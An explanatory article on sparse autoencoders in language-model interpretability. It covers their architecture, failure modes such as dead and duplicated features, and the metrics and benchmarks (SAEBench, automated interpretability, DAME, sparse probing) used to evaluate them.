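# Metrics for sparse autoencoder features: interpretability, disentanglement, coverage and robustness

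## What sparse autoencoders do and why they are hard to evaluate

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part is called a *feature*, a learned unit of the SAE that is ideally active when the text involves some concept, such as France, and inactive otherwise. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, took up the method for language models in 2023 and have since trained SAEs with a few hundred to tens of millions of features. The results have proved harder to judge than to produce, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Without one, researchers can't check directly whether an SAE's features are correct, so they rely on indirect measures.

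### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and it uses these lists to predict the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much SAE research, each list has 2,304 numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the human brain, which is also hard to decode.

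The simplest way to study a network is to look at what makes each of its neurons, the individual computing units, respond. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but others do not. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is *superposition*. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern across many entries of the list. A 2,304-dimensional space can hold only 2,304 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them that stays small as long as few concepts are present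 at once. A single neuron then takes part in many patterns, so its own behaviour looks jumbled.

Some researchers now question this account. Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026, as a working hypothesis, that most of the apparent jumble came from faults in the early image models and from weak tools. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), found that most neurons in one Qwen language model have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest, although some were "genuinely polysemantic", with several unrelated roles. If these findings hold widely, the case for SAEs weakens, because SAEs are meant to separate concepts that may be less mixed together within neurons than researchers thought.

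### Encoding and decoding

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns the model's activations into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that are not. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form as follows:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the list of activations for one token. The encoder matrix W_E has one row of weights for each feature. To compute a feature's value, the encoder multiplies x by the feature's row, adds the feature's bias from b_E, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list h holds the values of all the features. The decoder matrix W_D has one column for each feature, called its *decoder direction*, which the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active. The full set of features is the *dictionary*,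 and the number of features is its *width*.

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity and is the sum of all feature values multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Most versions also fix the length of each decoder direction at 1 or build that length into the penalty. Otherwise, training could halve every feature value and double the length of every decoder direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

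A toy example shows the trade-off. Suppose the activations are two-dimensional and the SAE has three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as weights, each feature has a bias of −0.2, and b_D is zero. For the activation x = (2, 0.1), the weighted sums are 2, 0.1 and −1.28. Adding the bias gives 1.8, −0.1 and −1.48, and ReLU leaves h = (1.8, 0, 0). Only one feature is active, and the decoder returns x̂ = (1.8, 0) instead of (2, 0.1).

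The squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. With λ = 0.4 the penalty is 0.72, for a total loss of 0.77. Using h = (2, 0.1, 0) would give a perfect reconstruction, but its penalty is 0.84, so the sparser, slightly wrong answer has the lower loss. As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the one active feature from 2 to 1.8, which makes the reconstruction worse than the best possible with one feature.

Later designs mostly change how the SAE becomes sparse. The SAE just described is a ReLU SAE. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a batch of tokens, so a token can have more or fewer than k active features. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero, leaving the rest unchanged. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries of increasing size, up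 to the full width. Each is trained to rebuild the activations on its own, which encourages the SAE to learn general features alongside specific ones. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models.

### Dead features and feature splitting

Width is the choice with the most visible consequences. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Some features closely matched concepts. One in the largest SAE responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

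Many other features were *dead*, meaning that they never became active in the sample of 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues tested. About 2% of the features were dead in the narrowest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest. The widest SAE therefore had about 12 million working features out of 34 million, so its nominal width is a poor measure of how much it contains. A feature for a very rare concept could also look dead in a sample of that size.

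Widening a dictionary can also cause *feature splitting*. A narrow dictionary may have one feature for animals, while a wider one has separate features for dogs, birds and fish and none for animals in general. Both may reconstruct the activations well, and neither is clearly correct. The common view has been that features keep splitting into more specific ones as width grows, so no particular width is the natural choice.

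Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, dispute this. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 and found that about 70% of the features at width 4K had matches in all five larger SAEs (8K to 131K). They also tracked features in three concept hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species), where some general features faded as the dictionary grew and then returned at larger widths alongside more specific ones. This suggests that splitting happens partly because dictionaries are still too small. The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, so SAEs trained on a chat model's token-by-token activations may behave differently.

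### Reconstruction against sparsity

For years, researchers judged an SAE mainly by how well it reconstructs activations at a given level of sparsity. They measure sparsity with *L0*, the average number of features active on one token, so a lower L0 means higher sparsity. To compare designs, they train several SAEs of each design at different values of L0, plot reconstruction quality against L0, and prefer the design with the higher curve.

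Reconstruction quality itself has more than one measure. The most direct is the squared error, or equally the *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. But a small error could fall on something the model depends on, and a large one on something it ignores. *Loss recovered* therefore measures the effect on the model's predictions. The experimenters run the model, replace its activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the model finish its computation. The score is

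(H* − H0) / (H_orig − H0)

where each H is a cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H0 the loss after the experimenters set the activations to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does no harm, and a score of 0 that it is no better than zeros.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the untouched model, 2.4 with the SAE inserted, and 10 with zeros in its place. Loss recovered is (2.4 − 10)/(2.0 − 10) = 0.95, even though a rise of 0.4 in cross-entropy means that the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, only about two thirds of the probability it gave before. The score is high because zeros damage the model so badly that almost any replacement does better. With a milder baseline whose loss was 5, the same SAE would score 0.87.

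Leo Gao, the lead author of the TopK paper, raised this problem early, in a discussion under a post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024). He wrote that the zero baseline gives "misleadingly big numbers". Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate extrapolates from a general formula for how loss falls with computing power, but it suggests how large a drop in performance a score near 1 can hide.

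Even with a better baseline, an SAE could score perfectly on reconstruction and sparsity while explaining nothing. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1. Such an SAE could have a separate feature for every activation the model ever produces, with that activation as the feature's decoder direction. One feature would be active on each token, and the reconstruction error would be zero. The dictionary would be a lookup table, in which the features for two mentions of Paris would have no connection to each other.

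Principal component analysis, a classical method that Karvonen and colleagues ran for comparison, also rebuilds activations perfectly, but nearly all of its components are active at once.

Actual SAEs lie between these two cases, and the curve is a poor guide to them too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. On real models, Karvonen and colleagues ranked seven designs by loss recovered at L0 below 100. BatchTopK came first and Matryoshka fifth, but Matryoshka did best on five of their eight metrics in the usual range of L0. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good curve as necessary but not sufficient.

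### No list of true features

Experimenters can directly count the features an SAE has found in artificial data, because they put those features there, but they can't do this for a language model. Templeton and colleagues say they have no "gold-standard" way to assess a dictionary, and used training loss as a proxy because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features.

A model may not contain a definite list of true concepts to find. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in 2025 that it was unclear to them whether one exists. Peng and colleagues proved that the list is essentially unique if every activation is a sum of a few directions from one fixed list and the inputs are varied enough to combine those directions freely. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer active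 features per input, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs. Peng and colleagues point out that they do not prove that activations have this structure, and many researchers doubt it because SAEs trained in different ways learn different features.

This uncertainty has affected how much effort laboratories put into the method. Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority in 2025, after SAE features did worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful requests, but kept SAEs as a tool. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic in December 2026 from fully decomposing networks towards safety work expected to produce results within 6 to 18 months. In June of that year, researchers in the company's fellowship programme were still developing new kinds of SAE (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*,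 2026).

Without a list of true features to check against, researchers have to test a dictionary for the properties a good one should have. A dictionary can have one of these properties without the others. Its features are *explainable* if a short description, such as "is about France", predicts where a feature will be active. They keep concepts *separate* if, for example, changing the feature for the country a city is in doesn't change the model's knowledge of the local language. *Coverage* is the share of the model's concepts for which the dictionary has any feature. A dictionary with ten flawless features, for a model with many thousands of concepts, would be explainable and separate but miss almost everything. A feature is *robust* if it keeps responding to its concept when the text is reworded or comes from a new source. Features are *repeatable* if a second SAE, trained on the same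 activations from different random starting weights, learns the same ones.

### SAEBench

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, is the standard suite for such tests. It has eight metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing; feature absorption |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered |
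| Feature disentanglement | RAVEL; unlearning; spurious correlation removal; targeted probe perturbation |

The suite came with more than 200 SAEs, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. They cover seven designs (the five above plus Gated and P-annealing), three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score should come from the SAEs and not from their training data.

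Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight metrics into one score. The metrics have different scales and amounts of noise, and users want different things from an SAE, so any weighting would be arbitrary. In their results, widening the dictionary generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability but worsened feature absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Low L0 often helped interpretability, while high L0 helped reconstruction and some of the disentanglement metrics, so they suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. The rankings also did not always carry over between models. Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage in spurious correlation removal on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly for the metric to work.

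The suite tests the properties of a good dictionary unevenly. Half of its metrics concern the separation of concepts, and none tests robustness or repeatability. It addresses coverage only through concepts that have labelled data, such as professions, languages and the first letters of words, which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge are a small part of what a language model encodes. By 2026 researchers were also asking whether the suite's metrics can be trusted.

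## Scoring whether features can be explained

Researchers usually test whether a feature is explainable by describing it in words and checking whether the description predicts where the feature fires. People can do this for a few dozen features, but a large dictionary has millions, so researchers use language models for both steps. One model, the explainer, writes the description, and another, the judge, uses it to make predictions. This method, called *automated interpretability*, is the main way researchers compare how interpretable different SAEs are.

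### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 to explain single neurons. As Zhang and Wang (2026) describe in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, GPT-4 first reads five excerpts on which a neuron was most active, with each token's activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a short description of the pattern. It then uses only that description to predict a number from 0 to 10 for every token in new excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and near 0 if the description doesn't help predict them. This version of the test is called *simulation*. Bills and colleagues ran it on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher.

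Simulation is expensive because the judge has to predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) put the cost of scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 3.1 70B at $3,600 or more. They introduced two simpler tests, detection ($588) and fuzzing ($676). They also argued that a good description should work as a yes-or-no classifier. An SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so most of its variation comes from whether it fires rather than how strongly.

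To produce the descriptions, Paulo and colleagues run the language model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires. They give the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature fires, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed. In *detection*, the judge is given the description and a mix of new excerpts, and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In *fuzzing*, every excerpt has some tokens highlighted, and the judge predicts whether those are the tokens on which the feature fires.

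Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on the word "the" only in legal documents, but its description is just "the word 'the'". The description scores well in fuzzing because it picks out the right token, but poorly in detection because the judge will expect the feature to fire in nearly every English text. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

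They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 texts. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Scores from fuzzing and detection, the cheaper tests, therefore agree with human ratings about as well as simulation scores do, although none of the three agrees closely.

### The SAEBench version

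Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection in SAEBench. For each SAE, they sample 1,000 features that are not dead and record their activations on 2 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes the descriptions and acts as the judge. For each feature, it gets 14 shuffled sequences: 10 random ones, 2 with the highest activations, and 2 "importance-weighted" ones, drawn with probability proportional to how strongly the feature fires. It predicts which sequences activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

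This score has a high baseline. Most features are rare, so often none of the 10 random sequences activates the feature. A judge that always answers "no" without reading the description then gets those 10 right and the 4 activating sequences wrong, which scores 10/14, or about 0.71. Each activating sequence a judge correctly identifies adds 1/14, or about 0.07. If a dictionary averages 0.80 and the judge raises no false alarms, it has found only 1.2 of the 4 activating sequences per feature on average. A balanced version, which averages the accuracy on activating and non-activating sequences, would give the judge that always answers "no" a score of 0.5.

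The narrow range may be one reason the score separates designs poorly. Karvonen and colleagues note that it has been difficult to show statistically significant differences between SAE designs using automated interpretability. They also cite a 2024 finding by Anthropic's interpretability team that most variants performed about equally well, though better than the standard ReLU SAE. Korznikov and colleagues found that even dictionaries with partly random weights can score well.

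### What the score misses

A test can't reveal a wrong description if it never includes a case where the description fails. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random set of test texts will probably contain neither. If a judge predicts that the feature will never fire on these texts, a description that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score, and so would any other description. The reverse happens with a feature that fires on nearly everything, because the test contains no negative cases.

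SAEBench partly avoids this problem by including four activating sequences, but it favours strong activations. If a feature fires strongly on Socrates and weakly on Los Angeles, the explainer and the judge may be shown only Socrates, and a feature with two unrelated meanings will appear to have one. Paulo and colleagues found that when the explainer was given only the strongest examples, its descriptions were concise and specific, but they predicted weaker activations less well than descriptions based on examples from the whole range. Descriptions based on the whole range were sometimes too vague. A test that uses only the strongest activations would show neither problem.

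Descriptions can also be too broad. Zhang and Wang cite an example from Gao and colleagues' TopK paper, in which a feature fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop" but the explainer describes it as "stop". This description scores well in simulation because it covers every case where the feature fires, even though it also covers many where the feature does not. SAEBench's test can miss this error because all four activating sequences fit the description, and the ten random sequences may include none that do.

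A feature can score high without standing for one concept, because the score measures whether someone can describe the feature's behaviour in words. Zhang and Wang point out that an explainer with no length limit can list five unrelated triggers, and the judge will predict the feature well from that list.

A low score is also ambiguous because the explainer or the judge may have failed. The feature may follow a clear pattern that the explainer missed, or a pattern that is hard to see in the input. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. Its detection score was 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing when half the texts are activating.

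They propose *intervention scoring* for such cases. They generate text with and without artificially strengthening the feature, then measure how much more probable the judge considers the description given the altered text. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some features that look unexplainable in the usual test are therefore easier to explain by their effect on the model's output.

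### Scoring without a description

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided the explainer's errors by scoring features without an explainer. In their test, *intruder detection*, a judge sees five short texts, four that activate the feature and one intruder that does not, and tries to identify the intruder. All four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. Their active tokens are highlighted, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder so that the markings don't reveal it. Random guessing would score 20%.

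Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI first took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% with the strongest activations. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually scored lower than the human judges but ranked the features in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.85. That correlation is higher than for any of the tests that use descriptions, although in those comparisons people rated descriptions instead of doing the same task as the judge. The judge still has to be a capable model, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time.

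The test only mildly discourages mixed features. Suppose a feature fires equally often on Socrates and Los Angeles, and the judge recognises both topics. Half the time, the four activating texts split three to one, and the judge has to guess whether the intruder is the lone activating text or the real one. Otherwise, the texts split two and two or all share a topic, and the intruder stands out. The expected score is 75%, above the average Paulo and Belrose found for real features.

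Paulo and Belrose used a variant of the test that helps show whether yes-or-no scoring is enough. The judge saw five texts that all activated the same feature, four at one strength and one at another, and had to pick the odd one out. If most features simply signalled that one concept was present, the judge could do no better than chance, which is 20%. Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, but only about 13% of the time with four weak texts and one strong one. Strong and weak activations of the same feature therefore often differ recognisably, but not in the consistent way that a simple scale from weak to strong would produce.

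Intruder detection needs a capable judge for every feature. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute, which uses a 22-million-parameter embedding model to check whether texts that activate a feature are more similar to one another than to other texts. Its scores correlated with human intruder scores at only 0.48, probably because the small model encodes the whole context and gives little weight to the highlighted tokens.

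### How much the pipeline moves the score

Every automated test involves choices unrelated to the SAE, such as which texts to use and which model writes the descriptions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (July 2026) measured how much these choices matter. They scored about 250 features per experiment in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger open model, and changed one thing at a time: the collection of texts (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code), the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, or the wording of the description.

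They report the results as an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the pipeline changes, while a value near 0 means the differences between features mostly disappear. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues consider values below 0.5 poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
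|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

*Intraclass correlations for Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B, from van der Ben and colleagues.*

Detection was the most stable of the three, and fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even though it had agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. The low values for the random draw are the most worrying, because a feature's interpretability should not depend on which examples the software picks. Changing the text collection could have a real effect, since a feature for computer code may be harder to recognise in Wikipedia. But scores also changed a great deal between the Pile and C4, which are both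 general collections. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than chance would predict, which for about 250 features is an average of less than one shared feature.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared these effects with that of the SAE's design, using BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard SAEs. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the design for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus-8B, the text collection accounted for 50% and the design for 11%, the design's largest share in any test. Differences between designs were also inconsistent, with Matryoshka and standard SAEs differing by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation on Pythia-160M but by almost nothing in fuzzing.

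These shares describe individual features' scores, which are less steady than a dictionary's average. Averaging over 1,000 features, as SAEBench does, shrinks errors from the random draw by a factor of about 30 if they are independent. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four text collections. The study therefore most undermines picking out the "most interpretable" features for further work. It also casts doubt on comparisons between papers that used different pipelines, because the gaps between SAE designs are often as small as that range. SAEBench avoids most of this problem by using the same pipeline for every SAE, though its scores still vary somewhat from run to run.

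### From single features to the dictionary

A dictionary's score is usually the plain average of its features' scores. Zhang and Wang argue that this hides problems, because some features matter far more than others. In their ideal dictionary, features and concepts match one to one, and four of their five criteria follow from this. Every concept should have a feature (completeness), and only one (non-redundancy). Every feature should stand for a single concept (monosemanticity), and no feature should stand for nothing (no dead features). The fifth criterion, sparsity, is that only a few features should be active on any input, because a person can't make sense of an explanation with a thousand parts.

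The criteria also show why width is hard to choose. With fewer features than concepts, some concepts must share a feature or go without one, and with more features than concepts, some features must be dead or duplicates.

Some of the criteria are easier to measure than others. Zhang and Wang measure completeness by reconstruction error, but Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data showed that this is a weak substitute. The criteria can also conflict. Across 246 SAEBench SAEs, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between loss recovered and the automated interpretability score, so SAEs that preserved the model's predictions better tended to have features that were harder to explain.

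Their main addition is *dominance*, a feature's share of the total activation on a token:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i on token x, and the sum runs over all features. If three features are active with values 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. A feature's overall dominance is its average share across all tokens, including tokens where its share is zero.

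Activation is unevenly spread across features. In the median SAE, 3.3% of the features account for half of the total activation, and the ten that fire most often, out of thousands, account for 7.8%. In some SAEs those ten account for more than 30%. Sparser SAEs also tend to have more dominant features, so Zhang and Wang suggest that a sparsity penalty may work partly by concentrating activity in a few features instead of separating concepts more finely. A plain average over features gives the same weight to a feature that contributes to almost every reconstruction as to one that hardly ever fires.

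### Ranking examples by strength

Zhang and Wang's test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), changes both the choice of features and the task. For each SAE, they leave out features that fire in fewer than 80 of the sampled sequences, rank the rest by dominance, divide them into quarters and draw 20 features from each quarter. Mistral 7B, a small open model, describes each feature using the 20 sequences where that feature fires most strongly. The instructions limit descriptions to 15 words to stop the model from listing several unrelated triggers, but the descriptions average about 23 words.

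The test uses other sequences, which Zhang and Wang sort into high, middle and low activation. In each of 20 questions, the same model is given one sequence from each group and ranks the three by activation strength, using only the description. The score is the share of questions with the whole order right, and random guessing would average about 17%. Because every question includes all three groups, rare features no longer go untested, except those excluded by the 80-sequence minimum.

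To show that ranking captures information yes-or-no tests miss, Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the cases of high and middle strength. Both descriptions agreed on where the feature fired, so yes-or-no tests had little basis for choosing between them. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, predicting strengths on a fixed scale did so for 67, and the yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

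Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features. Features in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the other three quarters. The results differed by design:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest (points) | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 49 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 100 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 50 |
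| P-annealing | 67.1% | −3.2 | 292 |
| ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 1,383 |

*DAME scores from Zhang and Wang.*

The differences for JumpReLU and Gated are not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that these SAEs had too many active features for any to be dominant. The median Gated SAE had more active features per token than the activations had dimensions, so it was hardly sparse.

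The overall difference of 2.3 points is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0000001), but it is small, at less than half a question out of 20, or 0.28 standard deviations. About a third of the SAEs did not show it. In the GPT-2 Small SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained themselves, the most dominant quarter did better than the rest by 2.7 points.

The direction of the result held up in several checks, but its size varied. Dominant features fire more often, but comparing them with other features that fire about equally often still left a gap of about 2 points. Allowing descriptions of up to 60 words didn't close the gap. On six SAEs, Zhang and Wang combined two explainers with two judges, and the average gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points. Its size therefore depends heavily on the explainer and judge models, as van der Ben and colleagues' results would suggest.

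The results for larger models are weaker. The most dominant quarter scored lower in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. If dominance made no difference, about half of the SAEs would show a lower score by chance, so the Qwen3 results show no general tendency. Zhang and Wang nevertheless take the results for larger models as evidence that the problem also occurs at larger scales.

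A low DAME score also may not mean that a feature mixes concepts. Zhang and Wang chose two SAEs for their large DAME gaps (about 12 and 10 points), but a yes-or-no test of the same features showed no gap. The descriptions apparently predicted where the dominant features fired as well as they did for other features, but were worse at predicting how strongly they fired. A feature for a single concept could behave like this if its strength depended on something that a short sentence leaves out. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the score is only evidence about monosemanticity, not proof of it.

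Their stronger evidence comes from artificial data, where they know the concepts and need no language model as a judge. They trained 105 SAEs on data built from 128 concepts and measured how much more closely each feature followed its best-matching concept than its second-best. In 71 of the SAEs, this margin was significantly smaller for the most dominant quarter of features. Dominant features had an average correlation of 0.45 with their best single concept, against 0.27 for other features. Their correlation with a combination of the form "concept A or concept B" was higher, at 0.62, against 0.36 for other features. At least in these SAEs, a dominant feature often seems to fire for either of two concepts.

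### Duplicated features and sharding

Dominant features are also more often duplicates. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They compare decoder directions rather than encoder weights because redundancy concerns what a feature adds rather than when it fires. Across about 95,000 pairs of features, pairs with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar descriptions (rank correlation 0.42).

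In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature, and this ratio was above 1 in about 72% of SAEs. Duplicates matter when removing a concept from a model, because ablating one feature may leave another that adds nearly the same thing.

Zhang and Wang use the term *feature sharding* for duplicate features that fire in different contexts. Two such features have similar decoder directions but different encoder weights, so they add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction in each context. For example, an SAE might have no general feature for colour, but one for colour in descriptions of people and another for colour elsewhere. None of the usual measures would show a problem, because the SAE stays sparse with only one of the two active at a time, its reconstruction is good and neither feature is dead. But someone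 tracing the model's behaviour would find a different feature in each context and might not realise that both contribute the same information.

The worked example uses a TopK SAE with about 65,000 features for Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The two features' decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder weights have a similarity of only 0.21. In a sample of Wikipedia text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, and they fired together on only 7 tokens.

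To test whether the two features have the same effect on the model, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 unfinished phrases, such as "His ultimate", and kept the 18 in which neither feature was active at the end. They then added each feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, at the same strength. One feature raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word in 15 of the 18 phrases and the other in 16, by similar amounts. The average rise was clearly larger than for two unrelated features that fired about as often. Zhang and Wang had picked "aim" after an exploratory search, so the experiment shows that the two features can have the same effect, but not that they always do.

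The frequency of sharding is harder to estimate. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, but this alone is weak evidence because 80% of pairs with dissimilar directions did too. Zhang and Wang asked a stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the two features in such pairs stood for different cases of one broader concept, without telling it which pairs had similar directions. Its answer was consistently yes for 15.8% of the pairs with similar directions and 3.3% of the comparison pairs, but for about half of each group there was too little evidence to judge. In one of the clearer cases, one feature stood for "they" and the other for "he" and "she".

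Sharding is not always a fault. "The" and "whose" differ grammatically, but both are usually followed by a noun phrase, so a model could reasonably represent them separately and still make similar predictions about the next word. Whether an SAE should have one feature for both depends on how fine-grained its concepts are meant to be, which can't be determined from the similarity of decoder directions or from description scores.

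## Finding known concepts in the features

Automated interpretability starts with a feature and generates a description of it. Researchers can also start with a concept, such as "is in French", and look for a feature that matches it. This requires texts labelled for the concept, but no language model to write or judge descriptions. The labels can also show that a feature that seems to represent a concept fails to activate on some examples of it, a fault that descriptions tend to hide.

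### Sparse probing

Researchers usually look for a known concept with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from a model's activations or an SAE's features. A probe that can use every feature in a wide dictionary would reveal little about any one of them, because it could combine thousands of weakly informative features. *K-sparse probing* therefore limits the probe to k features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to neurons, and Gao and colleagues later adapted it to SAEs in their TopK paper.

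In the SAEBench version, Karvonen and colleagues run 4,000 labelled texts per concept, each cut to 128 tokens, through the model and the SAE, and average each feature's value over the tokens of each text. They then keep the k features whose means differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it. Suppose one feature averages 2.4 on French texts and 0.1 on others, while a feature for full stops averages 3.0 and 2.9. The French feature ranks higher because its difference is 2.3, although the full-stop feature is more active. They train a logistic regression on the chosen features, which adds up their values with learned weights to estimate the probability that a text is French. They then measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

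With k = 1, a high score requires a single feature that detects the concept. With k = 5, the probe could score equally well by combining a feature for French news with one for French legal prose and a few more, so a high score shows only that a small group of features contains the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports average accuracies of 0.72 at k = 1, 0.77 at k = 2 and 0.85 at k = 5 on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features.

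A low score at k = 1 can result from the concept's geometry rather than a flaw in the SAE. In a ReLU SAE, a feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary in activation space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such feature can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's examples from everything else. If other examples surround the concept on all sides, no single feature can match it exactly. Several features together may still do so, because the region where all of them fire can have many sides. The proof assumes that weights can be chosen freely, and training may not find the weights needed.

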